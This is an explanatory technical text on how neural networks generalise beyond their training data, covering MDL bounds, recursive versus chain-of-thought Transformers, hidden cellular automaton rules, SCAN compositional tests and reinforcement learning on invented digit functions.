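The proof uses the fact that a rule with an error rate above p fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Setting p to (L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n for a rule of L bits makes this probability at most δ · 2^(−L). These probabilities sum to at most δ over all rules. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits has an error rate no higher than its own p. The shortest rule that fits is no longer than the target, so its p is no higher than the target's. For a target of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 1%, the bound is about 0.7%.

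Chain of thought is the more general learner because it can represent rules that use the surroundings as well as rules that don't. Yang and colleagues show that this generality does little harm on fresh draws. A Transformer can use the markers in a trace to work out which tokens belong to the active frame, which takes a fixed number of extra layers. It can then add a large penalty to the attention score of every other token and apply the recursive model's rule to what remains. The construction assumes that attention selects only the highest-scoring position and that layers can multiply two values. The number of parameters grows by a constant factor, so a rule that takes |f| bits for the recursive model takes at most C|f| + C₀ bits for chain of thought, where C and C₀ don't depend on the task. If C were 3, the bound in the example would rise from 0.7% to about 2.1%, and three times as much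 data would bring it back down.

This compares upper bounds rather than actual error rates, but the experimental results are consistent with it. Yang and colleagues trained both learners on between 100 and 300,000 expressions and tested them on new expressions from the same generator. The recursive model needed fewer examples to start getting answers right, but with enough data, chain of thought reached the same near-perfect accuracy.

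### Shortcuts

Like the ordinary guarantee, this bound does not exclude a rule that errs only outside the seen domain. If such a rule is shorter than the target, MDL selects this shortcut because of the same preference for short rules that gave a good bound on fresh draws.

In a small example, the inputs are bit strings, and the target output is "yes" for a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s (0ⁿ1ⁿ) and "no" for everything else. Training covers every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 have the output "yes", so a rule that accepts only those two strings fits the training data perfectly. Listing them can take fewer bits than describing how to check that two blocks have equal length, but the list is wrong on 000111 and every longer string of the same form.

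Longer training strings would eventually remove this shortcut. If training covered every string of up to 20 symbols, the list would contain ten strings totalling 110 symbols, while the description of the general rule would stay the same length.

Other shortcuts don't get longer as the data grow. Suppose the task is to decide whether two marked points in a graph lie exactly opposite each other on the same cycle. Every "yes" example in training is a single cycle with the points opposite each other, and every "no" example is two separate cycles with one point on each. Checking whether any path connects the points fits any number of such examples, but it wrongly answers "yes" when the points are neighbours on one cycle.

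A model that reads a whole trace has more shortcuts of this second kind available. An intermediate result may equal the final answer throughout training, and copying a number is simpler than computing it. The recursive model can't copy a number that isn't in its active frame.

### Why a shorter rule must fail on a familiar subproblem

Let Π(x) be the active frame of a trace x. The correct next token depends only on this frame, so the target has the form f(x) = g(Π(x)), where g maps a frame to its correct next token. A frame can also be an input by itself, and it is its own active frame, so Π(Π(x)) = Π(x).

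A learner that reads only the frame and is right on one trace is right on every trace with that frame, by the same argument as for a known symmetry. Chain of thought can also learn a rule with this property, but Yang and colleagues give a condition under which it has not. Let h be a rule for whole traces that fits the training data, and let r be the shortest rule that fits when it reads only the active frames. They prove by contradiction that if h has a shorter description than r, then h changes its answer on at least one training subproblem when that subproblem appears alone.

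1. Suppose h gives the same answer on every training trace x as on its frame alone, so that h(Π(x)) = h(x).
2. Since h fits the training data, h(x) = f(x), and therefore h(Π(x)) = f(x). This means h would still fit if it read only the frames.
3. But r is the shortest rule that fits when reading only frames, and h is shorter than r, which is impossible.

So h(Π(x)) differs from h(x) for at least one training trace x. The trace and its frame alone have the same correct answer, and h is right on the trace, so h is wrong on the frame alone.

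The theorem guarantees at least one such mistake, but it doesn't establish how many there are or that any occur on longer traces. It also suggests a partial remedy, which is to include each subproblem in the training data as a separate sequence. Any rule that fits would then have to be right on the frames alone, so it could not be shorter than r. A learner might still use one rule for isolated subproblems and a shortcut for long traces.

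The condition is also stricter than necessary, because a chain-of-thought learner must describe both how to find the frame and what to do with it. Yang and colleagues construct a case in which the frame rule takes 1 bit to describe, finding the frame and then applying the rule takes 3 bits, and a rule that depends on the surroundings takes 2. MDL on whole traces selects the 2-bit rule even though it is longer than the frame rule, and the selected rule fails on the isolated subproblem.

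### Longer traces and deeper calls

Yang and colleagues tested the argument with six-layer Transformers of about 10.65 million parameters, trained from scratch. Both learners trained on the same expressions, whose traces had at most 595 tokens, until they were at least 99% accurate on held-out expressions within that limit. The written expressions are nested at most three deep, but some functions call themselves, so a short expression can produce a very long trace. The table gives the share of correct final answers.

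| Trace length, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Beyond about twice the limit, chain of thought does no better than guessing a digit at random, which would be right 10% of the time.

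In this experiment, the error rate itself must have risen beyond the limit. Longer traces offer more chances to go wrong, which could explain some of the errors, and *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* reports that in deeply nested logic problems, small errors made by language models propagate through the chain of reasoning. But if errors had stayed as rare as they were on traces of 298 to 595 tokens, accuracy on traces of up to 1.5 times the limit would still have been about 99%.

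Unfamiliar positions are a more serious alternative explanation. Both models use absolute position encodings, and positions well beyond the 595th token never occurred in training. The recursive model's positions restart in every frame, so few of them are new. The collapse on long traces may therefore come partly from untrained position vectors rather than from shortcuts. Resetting the positions is a benefit of isolation, but the theorem describes a different benefit.

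Other encodings might not have been enough, however. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) compares three position encodings in looped Transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, on nested arithmetic and logic. The training expressions had depths of 1 and 2. With every encoding, models that learned both depths dropped towards chance accuracy immediately beyond depth 2, even when given the correct depth at test time. The evidence is limited because two depths give a learner little to extrapolate from, and only one run in five per encoding learned both depths of arithmetic.

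Yang and colleagues also trained on calculations with at most ten problems open at once, then tested on deeper ones. Chain of thought became steadily less accurate with depth, while the recursive model remained accurate. The test required the recursive model to process more frames than in training, but none longer than the longest training frame.

Longer frames explain some of the recursive model's errors on very long traces. In the length experiment, no training frame exceeded 115 tokens, and leaving out test expressions with longer frames raised the model's accuracy in the last row from 76.4% to 85.0%. That row is also the least precise because its group was the smallest in the length test, with only 72 expressions.

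The invariance argument doesn't fully account for the recursive model's success either. The model's first frame contains the whole expression. An expression whose trace exceeds 595 tokens cannot have occurred in training, even as part of a larger expression, because the larger expression's trace would have been longer still. The first frame of every long test case was therefore new, and the model must have handled it by generalising from similar expressions. The argument does apply to deeper frames, which repeat. For example, the function accum_sum adds the numbers from n down to 1 to a given total by calling itself. Once both its arguments are digits, only 100 calls are possible, and each has the same answer in a trace of any length.

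*Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2026) provides separate evidence that decomposition helps. One model finds a subexpression that is ready to solve, a second replaces it with its value, and the two repeat this until nothing is left to solve. In Boolean algebra, arithmetic and propositional logic, this reduced the drop in accuracy at depths beyond those seen in training.

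### Planted shortcuts

Low accuracy alone doesn't show which wrong rule a model has learned. Yang and colleagues therefore built training sets in which a known signal always agreed with the correct answer. The signal was visible in the whole trace but not in the recursive model's active frame. They then broke this agreement in the test set and counted how often chain of thought gave the answer the signal indicated.

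In one construction, the expression is add(square(square(Z)), Y), where Z is a long calculation with the result z and all arithmetic is modulo 10. In training, Y is always z − z⁴, so the answer is always z. If z is 2, squaring twice gives 6, Y is also 6, and their sum is 2. A chain-of-thought model can therefore skip the final arithmetic and copy the 2 from earlier in the trace. In the test set, Y is a newly chosen digit. If z is 2 and Y is 1, the correct answer is 7, but copying still gives 2.

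The recursive model's top frame receives the value 6 but not the 2. Squaring twice turns 2, 4, 6 and 8 all into 6, so the model can't work backwards from 6 to z.

The other constructions hide different signals. The table shows the results after the agreement was broken, on 300 expressions for each.

| Signal that matches the answer in training | Recursive model, correct | Chain of thought, correct | Chain of thought, follows the signal |
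|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a long subcalculation | 87.3% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
| Digit used inside a helper whose result is discarded | 86.0% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| Sum of the first three results inside a subcalculation | 95.7% | 10.3% | 88.0% |
| Sum of the last three | 99.7% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
| Sum of the positions at which a subcalculation returns 0 | 97.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% |
| Whether the final answer is at an odd or even position | 99.7% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

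Chain of thought scored at least 99.7% in all six cases on new expressions that still had the agreement. This is stronger evidence for the theory than the length test, because the subcalculations came from the same distribution in training and testing, so unfamiliar positions are an unlikely cause of the errors. Most of the wrong answers are also the ones the shortcut would give.

This is still evidence about planted shortcuts, whose signals agreed with the answer in every training example. Such perfect agreement may be rare in traces that nobody designed for the purpose. Yang and colleagues also left out two kinds of construction in which the recursive model can fail. In the first, the top frame didn't contain enough information to determine which subproblem's result to return. In the second, the frame contained a value from which the model could recover the hidden signal, so it could learn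 the same shortcut as chain of thought. Leaving these cases out is reasonable when testing the effect of hiding the signal, but they show that isolation only protects against shortcuts that lie outside the frame.

### Supplying the decomposition

The recursive model's advantage comes from knowledge built into the set-up. The program that writes the traces encodes how to divide each expression and what each subproblem needs. When the trained model writes a call or a return, ordinary software opens or closes the context. So the learner has to work out what to do within a frame, but not what the frame should contain.

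A badly chosen frame makes some errors unavoidable, as a false symmetry does. Suppose one calculation sets x to 2, another sets x to 3, and both later call double(x). The correct answers are 4 and 6, but if the frame contains the call without the value of x, a model that reads only the frame must treat both calls alike. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by having the program copy the values of all arguments into each call.

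A single continuous trace may also work if its format keeps each step simple. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes an earlier method, Turing Programs, in which each step copies the previous state of the calculation with a small local change. Transformers trained this way generalised robustly to longer inputs. Both methods break a long calculation into steps like those seen in training, but someone has to design the steps.

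Identifying the information a subproblem needs is straightforward for arithmetic on digits, where each function has an exact definition and depends only on its arguments. In ordinary reasoning, it is often unclear which earlier facts a subproblem depends on. A language model that divides up its own problems would have to choose those facts itself, and could leave out one that matters or include one that supports a shortcut.

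## A cellular automaton rule with one pattern's outcome hidden

Training data can omit the correct output for an input and still contain enough information to work it out. In an experiment published in March 2026, the training data left out one of the eight outcomes that define a cellular automaton's rule but included later states that depend on it. A small Transformer often recovered the missing outcome, while methods that predict from similar inputs always got it wrong.

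### Rule 150

A one-dimensional *cellular automaton* is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, all the cells update at once, each based on its own current value and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a table of eight outcomes defines the rule, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Stephen Wolfram's standard numbering lists the outcomes for 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001 and 000 in that order and reads them as a binary number.

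In Rule 150, the new value is the XOR of the three cells, so it is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The rule's outcomes are 10010110, which is 150 in binary. Suppose training hides the outcome of 010, which is 1. The other seven outcomes fit two rules, Rule 150 and Rule 146, which differs only in giving 0 for 010. By the counting argument for tables, data on single steps give no basis for choosing between them.

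The pattern 010 still occurs in the training inputs. A random row of 101 cells, the width used in the experiment, contains it about 12 or 13 times. The training loss skips every cell whose new value comes from that pattern, so only its label is missing.

### Why similar patterns mislead

Changing any one of the three cells flips their XOR, so the patterns that differ from 010 in one cell (110, 000 and 011) have the outcome 0. Those that differ in two cells (100, 001 and 111) have the outcome 1, and 101, which differs in all three, has the outcome 0.

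Suppose a method takes a vote among the known patterns, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ for patterns that differ from 010 in one, two and three cells. The total for 0 is 3w₁ + w₃ and the total for 1 is 3w₂. If closer patterns weigh at least as much as more distant ones, 0, the wrong answer, wins or ties. Nearest-neighbour methods that use one, three, five or seven patterns therefore predict 0. Decision trees fail too, because any group of two or more patterns that a tree can form contains as many 0s as 1s, so removing 010 from its group leaves a majority of 0s.

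Kernel regression needs a separate proof because it can give some examples negative weight. Suppose the similarity of two patterns is r^k, where k is the number of cells in which they differ and r is between 0 and 1. The common Gaussian kernel has this form. If we code the outcomes as ±1 and fit the seven known ones exactly, the prediction for the hidden pattern is the correct answer multiplied by

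1 − (1 + r)³.

This factor is negative for every r, so the prediction always has the wrong sign. It is about −2.4 at r = 0.5 and approaches −7 as r approaches 1. The min-degree interpolator also gives −7 for this gap, so a preference for low degree would fail here as well.

With more bits, similarity-based methods need an enormous number of examples. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) proves that a kernel method needs at least (1 − ε)2^d examples to guarantee an average squared error of ε on every parity function of d bits. For 20 bits and an error of 0.1, that is about 944,000 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) finds a similar exponential limit on learning the parity of all d bits with any kernel that is unaffected by rotating the inputs, including the one that describes very wide, fully connected networks.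 These limits come from the method, and other algorithms need far fewer examples when the parity involves only a few of the bits and the learner can choose its inputs.

### A wrong prediction shows up one step later

Take a row of seven cells with a single 1 in the middle, and treat the two ends as neighbours. The two candidate rules then give these rows:

| | Rule 150 | Rule 146 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0001000 | 0001000 |
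| After one step | 0011100 | 0010100 |
| After two steps | 0101010 | 0100010 |

After one step, the rows differ only in the middle cell, which doesn't count towards the loss because it comes from the hidden pattern. After two steps, the middle cell of the true row is 1. This cell comes from 111, which is not hidden, so a learner that follows Rule 146 is penalised for predicting 0 there.

The paper reporting the experiment used a solver that treats the hidden cells as unknowns. Two steps were enough to determine them in every sample, so the result does not depend on choosing a convenient row.

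The inference works only if the same rule applies at both steps. If the rule could change between steps, a learner could keep the wrong outcome for 010 in the first step and remove the error by giving 101 the outcome 1 in the second.

### Training through several steps

The model is a two-layer Transformer trained on 20,000 samples, with ten random seeds. It predicts the next row for four steps, using each prediction as the next input. The loss counts only the visible cells at each step.

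*Soft unrolling* feeds the network's predictions back in as probabilities, such as 0.3. A small change to a first-step prediction changes later predictions smoothly, so gradient descent can use a visible error at step two to adjust the prediction for a hidden cell at step one. *Hard unrolling* rounds each prediction to 0 or 1 before feeding it back. The later errors still occur, but rounding blocks their gradient from reaching earlier predictions. Without unrolling, no training error depends on the prediction for the hidden pattern.

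| Training method | Accuracy on hidden outcomes |
|---|---|
| No unrolling | 63.1% |
| Hard unrolling | 65.5% |
| Soft unrolling | 96.7% |

Hard unrolling is barely better than no unrolling, so the visible consequences of a wrong prediction help little unless the training procedure can trace them back to that prediction.

The figures in the table probably come from an easier rule than Rule 150, because only 47 of 60 runs on Rule 150 succeeded even with soft unrolling. Each run made 220 passes through the data and either succeeded or failed completely. After 50 passes, none of Rule 150's patterns had succeeded with all ten seeds, while some patterns of Rules 30 and 106 had.

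Rules that depend on five cells took only 50 passes, even with 8 of their 32 patterns hidden. The paper's explanation is that the other 24 patterns constrain the hidden ones more. Within a single rule, hiding more patterns made the task harder.

For two of Rule 150's eight patterns, some runs settled on a wrong rule that still fitted the visible cells, even though the solver found only one solution. Soft predictions may explain this, because a network could write 0.2 for a hidden cell and then treat 0.2 as a 1 in the next step. This would not work with exact 0s and 1s. The network would have to turn the middle cell of the wrong row 0010100 into a 1, but the same row can also be a starting row, from which the middle cell must visibly become 0.

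### Evidence or prior?

The training curves suggest that the network inferred the outcome from later errors. On Rule 150, accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near 0% until accuracy on the visible cells reached about 85%, then rose quickly. The network was therefore consistently wrong at first, as the similarity-based methods are. If it had preferred XOR, it should have been right earlier. A likely reason for the delay is that a wrong hidden value produces a recognisable error only once the network is accurate enough on everything else.

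The learner still relies on a prior, because reusing one network at every step builds in the assumption that the rule never changes. This assumption makes the second step informative about the first.

The paper describes the result as "computation beyond interpolation", where "interpolation" means prediction from similar inputs. The result is a convincing counterexample to the claim that Transformers can only interpolate. A polynomial fitted to the outputs of two of the fully successful networks confirmed that they computed XOR.

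The comparison with other methods is uneven, however, because nearest-neighbour methods and random forests cannot pass an error back through an earlier prediction, so they couldn't use the evidence that the Transformer used. A learner with only a table of eight outcomes could also find the answer by running Rules 150 and 146 for two steps and comparing each result with the visible cells. The success therefore owes at least as much to training through several steps as to the Transformer. The paper also proves that a single Transformer block can implement any of the 256 rules, but these include Rule 146, so the proof doesn't explain why training ends at Rule 150.

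### Pairs of operators

The second experiment uses seven operators on integers: XOR, OR, AND, NOR, NAND, and left and right shifts of the binary digits. A small Transformer has to identify a chain of two operators from five integers and write out the calculation. There are 49 ordered pairs of operators. Training omits one pair at a time and includes about 3,000 examples of each of the others, so both operators in the missing pair still occur in other pairs.

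Averaged over all 49 choices of missing pair, the Transformer was right on 41.8% of examples of that pair, compared with 88–94% on pairs from training. Its accuracy ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%, depending on which pair was missing. Kernel regression averaged 4.3%, and nearest neighbours and an MLP scored 0% on every missing pair. The zeros are not strong evidence if these methods choose among whole pairs seen in training, because they then could not give the missing pair as an answer.

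A more informative comparison is with a method that first estimates a table for each operator from the training chains and then tries every pair. This method scored at least 99.2% on each of the seven missing pairs for which the paper gives details, so the training data contained nearly everything needed to solve these pairs, and the Transformer used only part of it.

Writing out the intermediate results improved accuracy. When the missing pair was XOR followed by OR, the model was 73.2% accurate when it wrote out the full calculation and 29.1% accurate when it only named the operators. Replacing the operator symbols with arbitrary letters made almost no difference, so the model did not depend on what the symbols usually mean.

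### Recovering an entire rule

A learner can recover much more than one hidden outcome if it has the right structure. *Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times* (Elser, 2020) describes a method that is given only a starting row and the row several steps later. The method treats the whole rule and all the rows in between as unknowns, and searches for values that make every cell follow the same rule at every step.

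Given rows of 30 cells five steps apart, the method recovered both Rule 30 and Rule 110, including the missing rows. It also worked on rules that depend on six cells. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ such rules, too many to try one by one.

For the solution to be unique, the starting row must be long enough that every possible pattern appears somewhere before the last row. Some data may still fit several rules. Elser gives the example of a final row whose cells are all the same, which many rules can produce.

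He contrasts his method with a neural network that Springer and Kenyon trained to predict the *Game of Life*, a two-dimensional automaton, several steps ahead. Their network could use different filters at each step, so nothing required it to contain the rule for a single step, even when its predictions were correct.

These experiments suggest that an unseen outcome can be recovered without knowing it in advance only if the seen data depends on it and the learner has the structure to use that dependence. Two-bit XOR without (−1, −1) fails the first condition because no training output depends on the missing one, and hard unrolling fails the second.

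### Evidence in view and evidence withheld

Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, vary the evidence and the learner's structure separately. Their automata run on an 8-by-8 grid whose opposite edges meet. Each cell's next value depends on its current value and how many of its eight neighbours are black, so a rule is a table with 18 entries, and 262,144 rules are possible. The model sees eight frames from a rule absent from training and has to predict the next eight. A prediction counts as correct only if all 512 cells across those frames are right.

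In the main test, the eight frames show every table entry needed for the prediction. In a harder test, some of those entries never occur in the frames, so the frames alone do not determine the answer. Guo and Liu therefore use rules in which a cell with three or four black neighbours has opposite outcomes depending on whether it is black or white. A model that has learned this can find the outcome for the other colour in the frames and reverse it.

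In a standard Transformer, a cell's 3-by-3 neighbourhood and the cell's next value are in different frames. Guo and Liu add the neighbourhood from the previous frame to the information at each cell's position, so both are available at the same position.

| Transformer | All entries in view | Some entries withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 25.8% | 5.3% |
| 2 layers, neighbourhood added | 99.9% | 73.2% |
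| 4 layers | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| 4 layers, neighbourhood added | 99.9% | 97.2% |

The standard models had access to the evidence but did not reliably learn to use it. Structure mattered more than size in the main test, where an eight-layer model with 6.6 million parameters completed 52.7% of the predictions, while a model with 2,600 parameters that stored each situation with its outcome completed all of them. The small model completed only 42.2% when entries were withheld, so its ability to look up evidence did not let it reliably fill in missing entries.

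These models infer a rule from frames in the input, while their weights stay fixed. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) tests two-layer Transformers in the same way, with the opening steps of a new automaton as evidence. In the Rule 150 experiment, the evidence is instead spread over the training set, and training on it changes the weights.

### Hints scattered over training documents

Language models can also infer a missing fact from evidence spread over their training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) examines whether removing dangerous knowledge from training data is enough to keep a model from learning it. In one test, a language model was trained further on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. Without any examples in the prompt or writing out its reasoning, the model could then state that the city was Paris and answer questions about it. In another test, models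 trained only on the outcomes of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this with the finding that language models can describe behaviour they have learned only from examples. In the Paris test, the distances are the traces, and the model interprets them using geography from its earlier training. But distances to several known cities almost completely determine a location, while scattered hints about a censored subject may leave many more possibilities open.

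## New commands built from known words

Someone who understands "walk twice" and has just learned what "jump" means can carry out "jump twice" without a demonstration. The meaning of "jump" alone doesn't determine the meaning of "jump twice", so the learner also relies on a prior learned from earlier tasks with other verbs. The second-level no-free-lunch result implies that no record of earlier tasks can guarantee that the next one resembles them. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks can acquire a useful prior this way, and how widely it applies.

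### A verb learned on its own

To test this, Lake and Baroni built a small command language called SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). A network reads a command such as "jump around right" and writes out the actions, here a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. The language has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 commands. The researchers used *recurrent networks*, which process a sequence one item at a time, and trained 180 versions with up to five runs each. The table gives the best average accuracy on four kinds of held-out command.

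| Commands left out of training | Best accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

Leaving out a random 20% of commands hardly matters. One network trained on only 4% of all commands was right on about 93% of the rest. In the other three gaps, a rule determines which commands are missing.

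In the last test, "jump" appeared in training only by itself, in roughly a tenth of all presentations, while the other verbs appeared in every kind of phrase. Many rules fit that data, including one that handles "jump" correctly on its own but does something arbitrary when other words accompany it. If the target were additive, the seen pairs would determine the missing ones, because they connect every row and column in a table of verbs against phrases. Here a symmetry would determine them instead. Exchanging "jump" and "walk" in a command exchanges the jumps and walks in the correct output, so a learner that is equivariant under this exchange can get "jump twice" from "walk twice".

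An ordinary recurrent network doesn't have this symmetry built in, and it didn't learn it in training. Lake and Baroni compared the network's internal vectors for whole commands by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The nearest command to "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the nearest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. "Turn left" probably did better than "jump" because the left-turn action also occurs in the outputs for commands like "walk left", so the network was trained to produce it within longer sequences.

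Not every SCAN word combines as "walk" does. "Walk left" means a left turn followed by a walk, but "turn left" means only the turn. Unlike "jump", "turn" never occurs alone, but this is only a hint that "jump" belongs with "walk". Lake and Baroni accept that the network may lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining ones was 38.3% with eight added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32, though a learner that sorts words into types would hardly need 32 examples to place one verb.

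A small translation experiment showed the same difficulty. The researchers added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", with a French translation, to the training data of an English-French network. The trained network translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy" correctly. It correctly translated all eight equivalent sentences with "tired", which had occurred in 80 different constructions in training.

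Follow-up work mostly confirmed the result for networks of that period. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) found similar failures when every word was familiar and only the combination was new. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports a somewhat higher score of 12.5% for recurrent networks on the "jump" test. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better still, but their errors followed no pattern suggesting they had mastered any of the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) is the main dissent, arguing that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. It also cites an experiment in which many recurrent networks differed only in their random starting weights and a few learned to compose functions, so the architecture allows the right solution even though training seldom reaches it.

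### Practice on invented languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, later changed the training instead of adding special machinery to the network. In *meta-learning*, a learner trains on many small tasks to get better at learning new ones. Each task is an invented language with random word meanings and rules. A Transformer receives a query to translate and up to 14 study examples with their translations. Remembering old meanings doesn't help because the language changes with each task, so the loss falls only if the network gets better at extracting meanings from the study examples and recombining them. After 100,000 such tasks, the researchers froze the network's weights and tested it on a new language.

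In the test language, words translate into coloured circles. "Lug" is blue and "wif" is green. "Fep" repeats the word before it three times, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after, so "lug fep kiki wif" means green, blue, blue, blue. The study examples show how each function is used, but the queries combine the functions in new ways.

Twenty-five people did the same task, and 80.7% of their answers followed the rules exactly. When the network sampled from its predicted probabilities, 82.4% of its answers did. On answers longer than any in the study examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The figures are close partly because a fifth of the target answers in training followed error-prone shortcuts modelled on people's mistakes. Lake and Baroni chose that share to match people's accuracy.

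The best of ten runs made no mistakes when the model always gave its most probable answer, which is a better sign of recombination. No training language had the same rules as the test language, even after renaming the words and colours. The same kind of Transformer, trained in the ordinary way on only the 14 study examples, answered no query correctly in any of ten runs.

People had priors before they saw any examples. When Lake and Baroni asked 29 other people to guess the meaning of seven unknown instructions, 27 gave each instruction a different output and 18 translated each word into exactly one circle. The preference for one circle per word is wrong for a language that contains "fep", and it accounted for about a quarter of the errors in the main test.

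For SCAN, the researchers shuffled the meanings of "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right" in nearly every training task, which was simpler than inventing grammars. The network had to infer the current meanings from ten study examples. The table compares this method with ordinary training of the same architecture.

| Commands left out of training | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
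| Longer commands with "jump" | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| Commands with "around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
| Commands with "opposite right" | 0% | 99.94% |

The improvement is large, but the shuffling also introduces the held-out commands during meta-learning, though usually with other meanings. For example, it can turn "walk twice" into "jump twice", where the correct action may be any of the six, including a jump. This is in effect data augmentation for the symmetry between verbs, with the extra requirement that the network look up each word's current meaning. The researchers supplied the list of interchangeable words but didn't tell the network which word goes with which action.

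Shuffling words never makes a command longer, and the trained network got every command wrong when the test required longer action sequences than training did. It also scored zero on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical formulas, although it was over 99% accurate on COGS sentences that put known words in new roles. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when the new task resembles the practised tasks, even if its queries don't resemble its study examples. Meta-learning alone won't enable a standard network to handle a new kind of task, so the distinction between seen and unseen applies to tasks as well as inputs.

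### What counts as new to a language model

Large language models also recombine new words when given a few examples in the prompt, without special training. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* mentions the possible explanation that predicting the next word in a huge collection of text is itself a kind of meta-learning. A document may introduce an unfamiliar term and then use it in several sentences, so a model that picks up the meaning from the first use predicts the later sentences better.

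Anyone can list SCAN's training commands and check that "jump twice" isn't among them, but a large language model's training text is often unavailable and always too large to check by eye. Searching it for an exact string can miss a problem that appears with different names or numbers. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* that exposure to test problems may inflate scores on easy examples, which makes it hard to tell reasoning from memory.

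Researchers therefore invent functions or languages, train a model on some and test it on others. The test items are then unlikely to have a close match in the original training text, though the operations inside an invented function are usually familiar. Another approach is to test on problems that need more complex solutions than any in training. Samiei and colleagues distinguish this from making the inputs longer, since a long string of repeated letters can be trivial while a short logic puzzle may take many steps. They argue that more data can't close the gap in complexity between training and test problems, because for any training set there is a problem that needs a more complex solution.

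### Eighteen functions for training, six for testing

Pang and Wang (2026) combine the two approaches in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters. The prompt gives the code of a function on strings of digits and one of its outputs, and the model has to find several different inputs that produce that output. One function replaces each digit with its distance from the next digit, and the last digit is compared with the first. For the output 22, the inputs 20, 31 and 42 all work.

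The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Training used 18 functions, with outputs of four to six digits and two answers per problem. On six held-out functions with the same output lengths and number of answers, accuracy was about 91%.

The model succeeded on new functions, but the test was easy because the held-out functions share basic operations with the training functions, such as sums and differences of neighbouring digits, and the model can read their code. Pang and Wang made the test easy on purpose to check whether the model had learned the task at all.

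Accuracy stayed above 80% when the researchers asked for three to six answers. But it averaged 5.3% over three runs on functions whose outputs are one digit shorter or longer than their inputs. In all the training functions, inputs and outputs have the same length.

These problems aren't necessarily hard, despite the low score. In one of them, the first output digit is the sum of the first and last input digits modulo 5, the last input digit is dropped, and every other digit stays the same modulo 5. The target output is 424331344. One valid input is 4243313440, which is the target with a 0 added at the end, and another is 3243313441. This problem also has a longer output than any in training and requires three answers, so the changed relation between input and output lengths may not explain the whole drop.

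The model mostly changed how it approached the problem. On the familiar lengths, it derived most digits from equations in 85% of its attempts. On the harder tests, except the one with more answers, it did this in less than 50% of attempts, and in the rest it guessed complete strings and checked them. In most failed attempts, the model kept guessing until it ran out of space. (Another language model classified the attempts, and it agreed with the researchers on 96 of the 100 they checked by hand.) A simple classifier could partly predict the model's choice of method from its internal state before it had written any reasoning, which suggests that the model was reacting to how the problem looked rather than to an analysis of it.

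### A remedy from more distant tasks

Pang and Wang then made half of the training set single-answer problems, such as reversing a string and adding 1 to every digit. These look less like the test problems, which have several correct answers. Accuracy on the held-out functions with familiar lengths hardly changed. On the functions that change the length, accuracy rose from 5.3% to 21.7%, and the share of attempts by derivation rose from 48% to 93%.

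They explain this by how training divides credit among the tokens of an attempt. Let p(t) be the probability of eventual success after the model has written t tokens. Pang and Wang show that, on average, training credits each token with the change p(t + 1) − p(t). Over an attempt, these changes sum to R − p(0), where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A step that fixes several digits at once raises p a lot, whereas ruling out one wrong string hardly raises it. If only one string of n digits is correct, a random guess succeeds with probability 10⁻ⁿ, so derivation has a larger advantage than when many strings are correct.

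A tighter limit on the length of an attempt and extra constraints on the digits also led to more derivation, as the theory predicts. But derivation doesn't guarantee correct answers. When three-quarters of the training problems had a single answer, the model derived its answers more often than with an equal mixture but was less accurate. It made more calculation errors and sometimes gave fewer answers than the problem asked for.

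When Pang and Wang instead added new functions of the same kind, with several correct inputs, to reach the same total, the improvement didn't appear. This control suggests that the useful prior came from what the extra tasks rewarded, and that having more tasks wouldn't have been enough.

The main caveat is that the researchers found the sudden switch to guessing in only one model, working near the limit of its ability, and a stronger model might not do it. They tried two others and set them aside. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 27.1% on the basic task after training, while Qwen3-4B reached 97.8% after 20 training steps, too quickly to show how a strategy develops.

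### Can one prior serve many tasks?

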